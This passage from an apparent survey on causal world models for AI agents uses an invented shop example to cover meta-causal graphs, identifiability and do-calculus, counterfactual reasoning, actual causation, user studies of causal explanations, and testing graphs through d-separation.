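If the shop alternates between two suppliers, overwriting 0.6 with 0.2 discards a number that will soon be needed again. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Meta-Causal Graph, a model for changes that recur. It is a collection of causal graphs with a rule for choosing between them. In the paper's example, pushing a door opens it only when it is unlocked. The lock is a hidden "meta state" that determines whether the arrow from pushing to opening is active.

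A neural network turns each observation into a list of numbers and matches it to the nearest of several learned prototypes, one for each meta state. A second network gives the probability of every possible arrow between variables under that prototype. The agent earns a reward for exploring situations where these probabilities are most uncertain. It then sets a variable and checks whether this improves its prediction of another variable's next value. If so, the arrow between them becomes more probable.

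Zhao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method can recover the meta states up to a change of labels. One assumption is that a single graph learned from mixed data would contain every arrow active in any of the states. To determine each arrow's direction, the agent also needs an intervention on exactly one of the two variables that arrow connects.

The method was tested in Chemical, a simulated system where the state of the objects determines which causal graph applies. In one version, with noise corrupting two of the variables, the method correctly predicted 63.2% of outcomes in unfamiliar states. FCDL, an earlier method that also learns several graphs, reached 57.8%, and a method that learns one fixed graph reached 35.6%. The reported spreads over eight runs were about 14 points for the new method and 10 for FCDL, so the difference between those two may be due to chance.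 The results support letting the causal graph vary with the state more strongly than they support the new way of exploring.

Using fewer prototypes than there were meta states made the predictions markedly worse, while using too many did little harm. This tolerance for extra prototypes is useful because a designer rarely knows how many states to expect.

The method assumes that the collection of graphs never changes and that the world only switches between its members, so it suits a shop with two familiar suppliers better than a shop with a supplier it has never used. The definition also requires any two meta states to differ in at least one arrow. A fall from 0.6 to 0.2 weakens the arrow from sales to stock-outs without removing it, so it would not count as a new meta state. Zhao and colleagues also note that some states may be impossible to reach by any intervention, and that interventions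 take resources.

### Repairing rules and inventing concepts

Sometimes an agent cannot describe a change with the variables it has. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that can invent new predicates, which are properties or relations such as being next to something. The agent uses predicates in the logical rules that make up its world model. These rules specify what each action adds to the current state or removes from it.

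The agent predicts the result of each action and compares the prediction with what happens. When no rule predicted a change, the agent builds new rules to explain it from templates that a person supplied. When a predicted change fails to occur, it deletes the rules responsible. It can also combine existing predicates into a new one and reuse it across rules. In a game where a character must cross a grid without stepping into lava, it created a predicate that corresponds roughly to "moving" and used it in the rules for both walking and dying.

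By step 23 the model had settled at 43 rules, 28 of which defined invented concepts. The agent died once and reached the goal on its second attempt, while PPO, a standard neural learner, first succeeded on its 129th. The learned rules also worked on a larger grid without further training. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that a logical learner should be expected to do better on a grid. Theirs also started with basic predicates and types that people had defined.

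The game's rules never changed, so the experiment shows that the agent can complete and correct its first model, but doesn't test whether it can adapt to a changed world. The game also has no randomness, and the agent can see all of it. In the shop, a rule that high sales cause stock-outs would fail on four days out of ten even under the old supplier, and this method would delete it the first time it failed. The researchers suggest probabilistic rules as a next step. The invented concepts have names like p2, so a person still has to work out what they mean.

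### A model that updated itself every day

EMMAA, a system developed at Harvard Medical School, kept causal models of diseases up to date at a much larger scale. It updated them by reading scientific papers, not by acting on the world or learning from its own experiments. In *A self-updating causal model of COVID-19 mechanisms built from the scientific literature*, Gyori, Bachman and Kolusheva describe its COVID-19 model, which typically took in 300 to 600 new publications a day.

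Several text-reading programs extracted statements such as "dexamethasone inhibits IL6", where IL6 is a protein involved in inflammation. EMMAA then matched different names for the same substance, merged statements that meant the same thing, and listed the sentences supporting each one. It also calculated a belief score that accounted for the typical errors of each source. An extracted statement could repeat an existing one, partly overlap with one, or be entirely new. Users could see the evidence and mark mistakes.

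By October 2021 the model contained more than 430,000 statements. After each update, EMMAA checked it against 2,738 observations about drugs and coronaviruses by looking for a chain of causes from the drug to the virus. It found one for 2,262 of them. This is a weak test because a graph this large contains many chains, and the researchers did not report how often EMMAA finds one for a drug with no effect.

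EMMAA's daily updates added statements or strengthened the support for existing ones. This suits biology, where the mechanisms mostly stay the same and scientists gradually learn more about them. It would work badly in the shop, where hundreds of old reports that high sales empty the shelves would outnumber the first few reports about the new supplier. Most of EMMAA's statements also give the kind of effect but not its size, so nobody could use them to calculate how much a treatment would help.

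The American defence research agency DARPA funded EMMAA from 2018 to 2021. Gyori Lab, which moved to Northeastern University in 2023, still lists the system among its applications but now works on other projects, including tools that help experts build and maintain scientific models. As of April 2025, the last change to EMMAA's public code was in October 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. It is unclear whether the daily updates continue.

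## Queryability: which questions the model can answer

An agent with an accurate, up-to-date causal graph still has to get answers out of it. A world model's queryability depends on the range of questions the agent can answer with it, whether the answers follow correctly from the model, and how much computation they take. An answer that follows correctly can still be false if the model is wrong. For example, if the shop's graph lacked the arrow from season to sales, a program could calculate the effect of a discount from the graph without error and still overstate the effect fourfold.

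A causal model can answer questions only about the variables it includes. The shop's graph can't predict the effect of opening on Sundays, because it has no variable for opening hours. How much a model specifies about its variables determines which questions about them it can answer.

### What each kind of question requires

*On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) matches each of Pearl's three levels to the kind of model it requires.

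| Level | Question about the shop | Model required | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How likely is a stock-out on a day when the manager offers a discount? | Joint distribution (a probability for every combination of values) | 0.45 |
| Doing | How likely is a stock-out if the agent imposes a discount? | Causal graph with probabilities | 0.375 |
| Imagining | On a slow-season day with a discount and high sales, would sales have been high without the discount? | Structural causal model | 2/3 |

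A model can answer questions about seeing even if its arrows don't point from cause to effect. A model that starts with stock-outs and works back to sales gives the same 0.45. Questions about doing require causal arrows, because the calculation has to remove the mechanism that normally sets the variable being changed and keep the others. Counterfactuals also require the functions that generate the probabilities.

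The extra detail can change how we judge a policy. In Bareinboim and colleagues' invented drug example, giving everyone the drug lowers survival from 40% to 25%. Their structural causal model also shows that only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. So the doctors were mostly right about whom to leave untreated.

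### A question in several steps

Suppose the shop still has its original supplier and the agent wants to know how a discount affects the risk of a stock-out. No arrow connects the two directly, so the calculation goes through sales. Averaging over the seasons gives the probability of high sales, which is 0.55 with an imposed discount and 0.45 without one. The mechanism for stock-outs then gives the risk:

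- with an imposed discount: 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.375
- without one: 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.325

A discount raises the probability of high sales by ten percentage points, and high sales raise the probability of a stock-out by 50 points. The discount therefore raises the risk of a stock-out by five points.

The agent can use the same four mechanisms to answer questions that nobody planned for. If it knows it is the busy season, the risk is 50% with a discount and 45% without. It can also reason from effects back to causes. For example, it can work out that 70% of the stock-outs under the old manager fell in the busy season. A network trained only to forecast sales would need new training for each of these questions.

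### From a graph to a formula

Often the owner has a causal graph and some records but no table of mechanisms, and the records may not cover every variable. Bareinboim (2025) describes a "causal inference engine" for this situation. The engine takes a query, a model and data, and reports whether the data and assumptions are enough to compute the answer. If so, a program can also produce the formula for computing it.

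The best-known test is the back-door criterion. A back-door path from discount to stock-outs is any path between them that begins with an arrow into the discount, whichever way the other arrows point. The shop's graph has one, D ← S → Y → W, which makes discounts and stock-outs move together for reasons other than the discount's effect.

Holding a variable fixed, by comparing only days on which it has the same value, can block such a path if the variable is a common cause or an intermediate step on it. But if two arrows on the path both point into the variable, the path is already blocked there, and holding the variable or one of its effects fixed can open it.

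A set of variables Z meets the criterion for the effect of X on Y if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that X affects. The effect is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summed over the values z of Z

In the shop example, the season meets the criterion. The records show stock-outs on 50% of discount days in the busy season and 25% in the slow season, so the answer is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. This calculation gives the same result as the longer one but needs no sales figures.

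The ban on controlling for variables that X affects matters because an analyst who controls for everything as a precaution can hide the effect they are trying to measure. If the agent also held sales fixed, it would find stock-outs on 60% of high-sales days and 10% of other days, whether or not there was a discount. It would wrongly conclude that discounts never cause stock-outs.

The back-door criterion cannot help if nobody recorded the season. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) describes the usual alternative, which uses a variable on the route from cause to effect. Suppose discounts affect sales only through a banner in the window. Staff put it up on 90% of discount days and, by mistake, on 10% of other days, whatever the season. High sales are 12.5 percentage points more common with the banner, on both discount days and other days. A discount makes the banner 80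 points more likely, so it raises the chance of high sales by 0.8 × 12.5, or 10 points. This figure is correct, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the season. It would be wrong if staff were more diligent about the banner in the busy season.

Do-calculus covers both methods and many other cases. Pearl (2012) reviews its three rules in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*. Each rule allows a change to a formula if the graph passes a test.

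| Rule | Permitted change | Roughly, when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(y \| do(x), z, w) = P(y \| do(x), w) | Observing z adds no information about y |
| 2 | P(y \| do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \| do(x), z, w) | z and y are connected only through the effects of z |
| 3 | P(y \| do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \| do(x), w) | Setting z does not affect y |

The aim is to remove every "do", because what remains can be estimated from records. For stock-outs, ordinary probability gives

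P(W | do(D)) = Σ P(W | do(D), s) × P(s | do(D))

A discount does not affect the season, so rule 3 turns the last term into P(s). Once the season is fixed, discounts and stock-outs are connected only through the discount's effects, so rule 2 replaces do(D) with D in the other term. The result is the back-door formula.

*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) proved that if a graph and observations of its recorded variables determine an effect, some sequence of these steps leads to a formula for it. Pearl adds that algorithms can find the formula in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. If the algorithms find no formula, the graph and observations do not determine the effect.

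### "Not determined by these data"

Without the calendar and the banner, the records cover only discounts, sales and stock-outs. The shop's real mechanisms fit these records, but so does a model in which the season has no influence and a discount raises the probability of high sales from 30% to 70%. The risk of a stock-out under an imposed discount is 37.5% in the first model and 45% in the second. Pearl calls a query identifiable only if all models that satisfy the assumptions and match the data give the same answer. These two give different answers, so the right output is "not determined by these data".

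The owner can conclude from that output that ten more years of the same records would not help. The owner can also use the procedure to decide what to collect instead, because it needs only the graph and a list of the recorded variables. Adding "season" to the list and rerunning the procedure would show that a calendar is enough, before the owner pays anyone to compile one. Even with a hidden confounder, the records may narrow the answer to a range.

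A failed search for a formula is less conclusive when the data are split across tables that cover different variables. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, construct a case with four recorded variables and three tables, each covering two of them. The question concerns two variables that never appear in the same table. The graph and the tables together determine the answer, but do-calculus cannot derive it. An agent that combines data from separate spreadsheets and finds no formula should therefore treat it as unknown whether the question can be answered.

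A language model asked the same question directly may give a number anyway. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on invented scenarios, each with a story, a table of data and a hidden structural causal model. The correct response to some questions was to decline. All twelve models worked out the graph from the story almost perfectly, but their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be determined when the graph did not support this. Even models that got nearly all the answerable questions right declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

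The error usually involved an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment. In one scenario, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, while a hidden property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. Even with the subsidy as an instrument, determining the average effect of irrigation requires a further assumption, for example that irrigation adds the same amount of erosion in every field.

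The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 96.1% of the right-or-wrong tasks on an exam modelled on real datasets and 90.4% on a harder one, so the weakness is not permanent. Consistency is a separate problem. GLM 5.3 passed 82.4% of the first exam's tasks at least once in three runs, but only 64.7% in all three. A program that applies do-calculus gives the same verdict on the same graph every time. Since the models read graphs from stories so well, it seems sensible to let them draft the graph and have the program give the verdict. However, those stories state the causes, and an agent in a real shop would not have such a story to read.

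### The causal hierarchy theorem

Some questions stay open however much data an agent has. Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, another model gives the same answers to all questions at one level but a different answer to some question at the next level up. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

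Observational data alone never determine what an intervention would do. For example, a model in which one hidden cause sets each day's season, discount, sales and stock-outs could reproduce the manager's records exactly, but in that model, imposing a discount would have no effect.

Answers to questions about imagining, unlike those about doing, usually depend on how chance works. The 2/3 in the first table is based on the assumption that one random number decides whether sales are high, with or without the discount. If chance acted separately in the two cases, the answer would be 0.2, even though every experiment on discounts would give the same results as before. This distinction makes no difference in some models, such as one in which the second of two variables always copies the first.

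The theorem is about what can be inferred from data alone, so it does not rule out causal inference. The back-door formula can calculate the effect of an intervention from observational data because the graph supplies assumptions, such as the absence of a hidden common cause, that neither the data nor more computing power can provide.

### The cost of an exact answer

Computing power does matter once the model is complete. The crudest method lists every combination of values. The shop model has 16 combinations, but a model with 40 yes-or-no variables has more than a trillion. Variable elimination avoids the list by summing over one variable at a time, as the stock-out calculation did, first with the season and then with sales.

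According to Han and colleagues, this takes roughly n × exp(w) time, where n is the number of variables and w is the treewidth, a measure of how densely the variables are connected. A simple chain has a treewidth of 1 however long it is, and the shop's graph has a treewidth of 2. At a treewidth of 50, the largest table in the calculation would have more than two quadrillion entries. Exact inference is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every graph. Speed could be a problem for a large business, where season, prices and staffing affect almost everything.

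Counterfactuals take more computation, but the increase is limited. The standard method builds a twin network, which has one copy of the variables for what happened and another for what would have happened. Both copies share the same random background factors. Han and colleagues proved that if the original model has treewidth w, the twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1, so the computation is at most about the square of the original. If the original's largest table had 2,048 entries, the twin network's would have at most about 4.2 million.

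When exact answers take too long to compute, a program can simulate the model many times and count how often an outcome occurs. With 10,000 simulated days under an imposed discount, the estimated risk of a stock-out will usually be within one percentage point of 37.5%, close enough to distinguish it from 32.5%. Simulation is much worse at estimating the risk of rare events. A harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the limit Dalrymple suggests for safety guarantees, would occur on average once in those 10,000 days, and often not at all.

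Other approximations pass messages between neighbouring variables until the estimates settle, or replace the distribution with a simpler one that is close to it. They can be fast, but their error is often hard to estimate.

### Counterfactuals from documents and event logs

All these methods start from an existing model. *Causal Cartographer* (2025) tries to extract a model from documents. One agent collects causal relations and joins them into a large network. A second agent answers counterfactual questions step by step, and the network limits which causal links that agent may use.

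According to the paper, this makes language models more robust at causal reasoning and reduces the cost of their answers. But the answers depend on which causes the documents mention. A journalist may write that a refinery fire raised prices and leave out a pipeline closure in the same week. The answers are also hard to check, because nobody can observe what prices would have been that week without the fire.

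An agent's own log is another possible source of answers to counterfactual questions. *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rovai, 2026) records an agent's observations as a list of small changes to a set of facts, such as where each person is. To answer a counterfactual question, a program replays the list up to a chosen moment, makes one change, and continues. The computation needed is proportional to the number of entries replayed, and a person can look up each entry.

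The log contains only what happened, so it cannot determine on its own what would have happened after the change, as one would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem. Rovai's design uses a simulator or a set of rules to determine this.

Rovai offers a shortcut for determining whether an event would still have occurred without a particular object. The program traces the event back to every earlier event that involved one of the same objects, then does the same for those events. If the removed object appears anywhere in this history, the event would not have occurred. The shortcut works only if the log is complete, events without the object in their history do not depend on it, and removing it causes no new events.

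The last requirement often fails. If the customer who bought the last coat had stayed at home, somebody else might have bought it, but the log has no record of that sale. Rovai tested the approach on CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects, using written annotations in place of the images. The shortcut alone answered 48.0% of the counterfactual questions correctly, and adding a rule of thumb for new collisions raised this to 59.9%. An older symbolic system scored 42.2%, and a neural network called ALOE scored 75.6%. On questions about which events led to a collision, where new events cannot arise, Rovai's program scored 99.9% and ALOE scored 96.0%.

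Rovai also reports a score of 100% on a new benchmark about life in a simulated village, but the program's own replay supplies the correct answers, so a perfect score was guaranteed. A shop would be a harder test. The shortcut treats every earlier event that shares an object with a later one as a cause of it, which is reasonable for collisions. In a shop, it would count a customer's complaint last week as a cause of today's coat purchase, even if the customer bought the coat only because it was cold.

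## Explainability: saying why something happened or was done

Suppose the agent offered a discount on a busy-season day, sales were high, and the owner asks why. The owner may want to know why sales were high, why the agent offered the discount, or why it believes discounts raise sales. A causal graph can help answer each question, but the answers may have little in common.

An agent mistook the 40-point gap in the manager's records for the effect of a discount, so it offered the discount, expecting to gain 40 for a cost of 20. That expectation correctly explains the agent's choice, if the agent did use the graph to decide. It explains the high sales poorly, because a discount adds only ten points. The agent's belief has a separate explanation, which is that the agent compared discount days with other days without allowing for the season.

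Explaining an event also requires arrows that run from cause to effect. Posner and colleagues cite a standard example from the philosophy of science. Given the angle of the sun, you can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, or the length from the height, but only the height explains the shadow. Similarly, a stock-out in the shop is good evidence that sales were high, but it doesn't explain why they were.

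To explain why it believes in an arrow, the agent has to give its evidence. The evidence for the arrow from discount to sales is the number of high-sales days in each season, with and without a discount. The agent can only appeal to common knowledge to justify the direction of the arrow between season and discount.

Missing arrows in a causal graph also need explaining. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes an agent that learned a causal graph while it learned to play part of the strategy game StarCraft II. The graph had no arrow from the number of workers to money, although human players know that more workers bring in more money. The paper attributes this to the agent not having experimented enough with building workers. Someone who saw only the graph might conclude that workers don't affect income, so it would help to record how thoroughly the agent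 had tested each pair of variables.

### What counts as the cause of one event

"Smoking causes cancer" is a general claim, while "David's smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about actual causation, or what caused a particular event. Lawyers often use the "but for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a case that this test gets wrong. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so the test implies that her throw was not a cause.

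Halpern and Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles such cases, and revised it in 2005. In Halpern's simpler version from 2015, something is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

1. The proposed cause and the event both happened.
2. If one changes the proposed cause, and if necessary holds some other variables at the values they actually had, the event does not happen.
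3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the first two conditions. Otherwise "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" could count as the cause of a fire.

Applying this to the bottle requires a model with variables for whether each rock hit it. Billy's rock did not hit it. If one holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, nothing hits the bottle and it survives, so her throw was a cause. If one removes Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle whichever other facts one holds fixed, so his throw was not a cause.

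The answer depends on which variables the model includes. If it includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the two throws look interchangeable, and the definition counts them together as a cause but neither one alone. The shop's graph has the same weakness. Suppose a coach party buys the last coats at noon, and an online order would otherwise have taken them at one o'clock. The graph has a single variable for high sales, so it cannot show that the coach party caused the stock-out.

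Engineers already use actual causality to explain breakdowns. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), for example, applies it to physical systems controlled by software. But researchers still don't agree on how to define it. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), Halpern and Pearl's definition is the most influential, and some researchers think no single definition will be enough.

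One of Halpern's examples illustrates the difficulty. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival under all three versions of the definition. Yet without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison. To address this, Halpern adds judgements about which situations are normal, but people may disagree about those.

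### Whether the discount was needed

In the rock example, the causes fully determine the outcome, but sales in the shop also depend on chance. The graph can therefore give only a probability that sales would not have been high without the discount.

In the busy season, sales are high on 80% of days with a discount and 70% of days without one. The table shows two of the possible breakdowns of how sales would have gone on each of 100 such days with and without a discount.

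| Sales would be high | Days, if discounts never deter buyers | Days, if discounts deter buyers as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| With or without a discount | 70 | 50 |
| Only with a discount | 10 | 30 |
| Only without a discount | 0 | 20 |
| In neither case | 20 | 0 |

Both columns give 80 days of high sales with a discount and 70 without. The discount was needed on the days in the second row, which make up 10 or 30 of the 80. The chance that it was needed on the owner's busy-season day is therefore between 0.125 and 0.375. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) gives the general formula for cases without confounding, which applies here because the season is fixed:

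max(0, P(y | x) − P(y | x′)) / P(y | x) ≤ PN ≤ min(P(y | x), P(y′ | x′)) / P(y | x)

PN is the probability of necessity, x is a discount, x′ is no discount, y is high sales, and y′ is other sales.

The shop's graph, all its probabilities and the results of any experiment with discounts would fit either column, so they are not enough to show which explanation of this one day is correct.

If we also assume that a discount never turns a day of high sales into a day of low sales, the first column is correct and the answer is exactly 0.125. This assumption seems reasonable for most shops, although some customers might take a discount as a sign of poor quality.

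*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) considers a weaker assumption, that a discount never lowers the probability of high sales on any kind of day. On a particular day, sales could still by chance be low with the discount when they would have been high without it. If chance acts independently in the two cases, the range narrows only to between 0.125 and about 0.32.

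Even the widest range implies that sales would have been high without the discount on at least 62.5% of such days. The same formula bounds the probability that the busy season was needed, with the discount left in place. Sales are high on 80% of discount days in the busy season and 30% in the slow season, so this probability is between 0.625 and 0.875. The season is therefore more likely than the discount to have been needed, whichever functions produce the probabilities.

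On a slow-season day with a discount and high sales, the probability that the discount was needed for those sales is between one third and 1. The owner learns much less in this case, because the discount may have been needed every time.

### What people do with causal explanations

Researchers often test explanations of an agent's choices by asking people to predict what the agent will do next. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* with 120 people who watched an agent play a simplified version of StarCraft II. The researchers drew the causal graph by hand, and their system learned the size of the effects as the agent trained. Participants could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. For example, the system could answer that the agent had built a supply depot instead of barracks because it needed more depots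 to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer, so anyone who always answered "I don't know" would get 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detail about actions | 10.20 |
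| Which variables the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanations did significantly better than either non-causal condition, but the detailed ones did not. Neither trust nor people's ratings of their own understanding differed significantly, so asking people whether an explanation helped may not show whether it did.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learned the graph itself from recorded games, although experts still chose the variables. Eight experienced players of strategy games predicted what would happen next in a smaller game. They got eight out of eight answers right with the graph and four out of eight with feature-importance scores instead. The researchers call this result exploratory, and eight answers per condition are too few to support firm conclusions. Two negative arrows running in opposite directions between two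 kinds of unit confused one player until the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off in production.

These participants were watching somebody else's decisions, but an owner may also want to use a causal graph to make decisions in a business they already know well. The evidence for that use is less encouraging. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 Americans how a new student could avoid gaining weight. Without extra information, 88.8% chose a healthy diet, which the researchers counted as correct. With a causal diagram 80.1% did, and with the same information as text 82.7%. More people chose a walk every weekend instead, which is also a reasonable answer, so the drop may partly reflect disagreement about what is best.

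A causal diagram raised the share of correct answers about managing type 2 diabetes from 69.9% to 86.6% among people without the disease. Among the 23 participants who had it, the share fell from 61.5% to 50%, but this could easily be chance. In repeat experiments with new participants, the diagram made people less confident about weight and more confident about diabetes. The researchers concluded that people can use causal diagrams but have trouble combining them with what they already believe.

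More recent work supports this. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, gave 337 people four questions about weight, retirement savings and diabetes. They answered 61.6% correctly with no extra information, 53.5% with causal text and 50.1% with a diagram. Two of the questions came from earlier experiments in which causal information had lowered accuracy, so the average may overstate the effect. People who relied only on the diagram did relatively well. Among those given text, people whose beliefs partly matched it did worse, perhaps because partial agreement is hard to reconcile. The shop's owner has years of opinions about discounts and could well be in that position.

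The wording beside a graph seems to matter less. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people causal graphs with either a plain description or a story containing the same facts. Accuracy was 87.9% with the description and 91.5% with the story, but the main analysis did not establish whether stories help at all. Everyone saw a graph, so the experiment could not measure what the graph contributed.

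In a second study, 24 people could switch between the graph and both texts. All of them used the graph, its arrows or its numbers to orient themselves. But when reading the arrows, they were often unsure whether an effect was positive or negative, or which of several competing paths was stronger.

*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews evidence that explanations improve decisions in some settings but also encourage uncritical agreement. Such agreement weakens oversight, because the shop's owner needs to notice that an arrow is missing in the agent's model. Noticing this is a different skill from predicting the agent's next move, which someone could learn to do well while still accepting the agent's mistakes about the world.

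### Deciding what to leave out

Some causal graphs are too large to explain in a short paragraph. A map of the causes of obesity made for the British government has more than 100 variables. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested whether cutting such diagrams down to the paths relevant to one decision makes them more useful. On questions about weight, people chose the intended answer 84.1% of the time with the short diagrams, 68.1% with the full diagram and 68.3% with no diagram.

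In a later experiment on twelve everyday topics, the short diagrams raised accuracy from 54.0% to 74.6%. Adding two variables and two arrows to them lowered accuracy to 63.3%, which was not significantly better than no diagram. Highlighting the relevant paths in a full diagram also helped, so people seem to have trouble working out which part of a diagram to use.

The researchers already knew the intended answer when they shortened the diagrams. But an agent has to use its own model to decide what is relevant, and if that model is wrong, a short explanation may mislead people more than a long one would.

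A short diagram can influence people's advice even when all its arrows are correct. In one question, an overweight man watches television and cooks at weekends. The short diagram was a chain in which food advertisements affected diet and diet affected weight. Without a diagram, 1% of people advised him to skip the commercials and 96% advised him to add vegetables to his recipes. With the short diagram, 44% chose the commercials and 55% the vegetables. With the full diagram, 12% chose the commercials. Kleinberg and Marsh treat neither answer as strictly correct, but note that changing the direct cause is more likely to work in a chain like this.

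Designers therefore need a rule for what to cut. Madumal and colleagues kept the variables in the first and last links of a causal chain and dropped any in between. This loses nothing in a short chain, but it can in a longer one. Suppose a discount puts a banner in the window, the banner brings in more visitors, the visitors raise sales, and sales raise profit. The explanation would leave out the visitors, so if a discount failed, the owner would not know to check whether more people had come in.

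A rule can also rank causes by importance. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) describes a responsibility score for each fact, 1 / (1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the fact being scored became decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, seven other supporters would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote decided the result, so each supporter scores 1/8. If the candidate wins by 10 to 9, each supporter scores 1. The score does not account for what the listener already knows.

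In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl make explanation depend on what the listener knows, so a fact the listener already knows cannot explain anything to them. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) describes such an explanation as ruling out some of the situations the listener considers possible. It also mentions an extension to questions of the form "why P rather than Q?". For example, if the owner asks why sales were higher today than yesterday, and both days were in the busy season, the season cannot explain the difference, but the discount may.

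However, leaving out known facts can mislead. An owner who knows it is the busy season but not that there was a discount would be told only "because there was a discount". That is new information, but it suggests the discount made the difference, when on at least 62.5% of such days it did not. Adding "sales would probably have been high anyway" would correct that impression.

Another option is to start with a short answer and let people ask for more. When Deng and colleagues asked 24 participants about ideal explanations, 21 wanted them layered or available on demand. But people may not ask for what they need. Kleinberg and Marsh let 800 people choose how much information to see before each decision. They chose no diagram 21% of the time and were then right in 64.6% of cases, compared with 80.2% when they chose the short diagram. More detail also can't reveal anything missing from the agent's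 model. If the shop agent's graph has no arrow from season to sales, even the fullest explanation will mention only the discount.

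## Falsifiability: how a causal graph can be shown wrong

A wrong graph can produce fluent but wrong explanations, so somebody has to compare the graph with evidence. A causal graph is falsifiable if it rules out some patterns in the records or some results of interventions. Most of these are ruled out by the graph's missing arrows. The arrow from discount to sales allows a discount to affect sales but sets no minimum for the effect. The missing arrow from discount to stock-outs is stricter, because it rules out any effect of discounts on stock-outs except through sales.

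### Reading testable claims off a graph

A rule called d-separation shows which variables should be independent if the graph is right. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Semantic Separation*, set out the standard definition, which amounts to a procedure for any two variables and a set of known ones:

1. List every path between the two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point.
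2. Check whether each path is blocked, by the same rules as in the back-door criterion. A known intermediate step or common cause blocks a path. So does a collider, a variable that both neighbouring arrows point into, unless it or something it affects is known.
3. If every path is blocked, the two variables are d-separated, and they should be independent once the known variables are held fixed.

Colliders, which are variables affected by two or more others, are the least intuitive part of a causal graph. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, procrastination and test anxiety both affect exam grades but are unrelated to each other. Among students with low grades they become related, because a student who did not procrastinate is more likely to have been anxious.

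In the shop's graph, two paths connect season to stock-outs, S → Y → W and S → D → Y → W. Two more connect discount to stock-outs, D → Y → W and D ← S → Y → W. All four pass through sales as an intermediate step, so knowing sales blocks them all. The graph therefore implies that stock-outs are independent of discount and season once sales are known. On days of high sales, goods should run out equally often in both seasons, with or without a discount.

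A large graph can imply exponentially many conditional independencies, but most follow from the others. If the graph has no hidden variables, it is enough to test whether each variable is independent of those it does not affect, given its direct causes. Hidden variables make it difficult even to list the necessary tests. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds each next test in a reasonable time, although the full list may still be very long.

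An unexpected independence is weaker evidence against a graph than an unexpected dependence. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that two routes from one variable to another can cancel out. If discounts raised sales but also led staff to order extra stock, the records might show no link between discounts and stock-outs, even though discounts affected stock-outs through both routes.

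### A violation and its possible repairs

Suppose the owner checks the 500 days of high sales in the manager's records and finds these invented counts:

| Days of high sales | Number | With a stock-out |
|---|---|---|
| Busy season, discount | 320 | 224 (70%) |
| Busy season, no discount | 70 | 49 (70%) |
| Slow season, discount | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Slow season, no discount | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| All with a discount | 350 | 232 (66%) |
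| All without a discount | 150 | 69 (46%) |

If the graph were right, a gap as large as the one between the last two rows would arise by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. This calculation assumes that the days are independent, and the evidence would be weaker if one stock-out often lasted several days. The overall rate is still 60%, so an owner who checked only that number would miss the problem. Changing the number would not make the graph fit the data, because the graph requires the same rate in every row.

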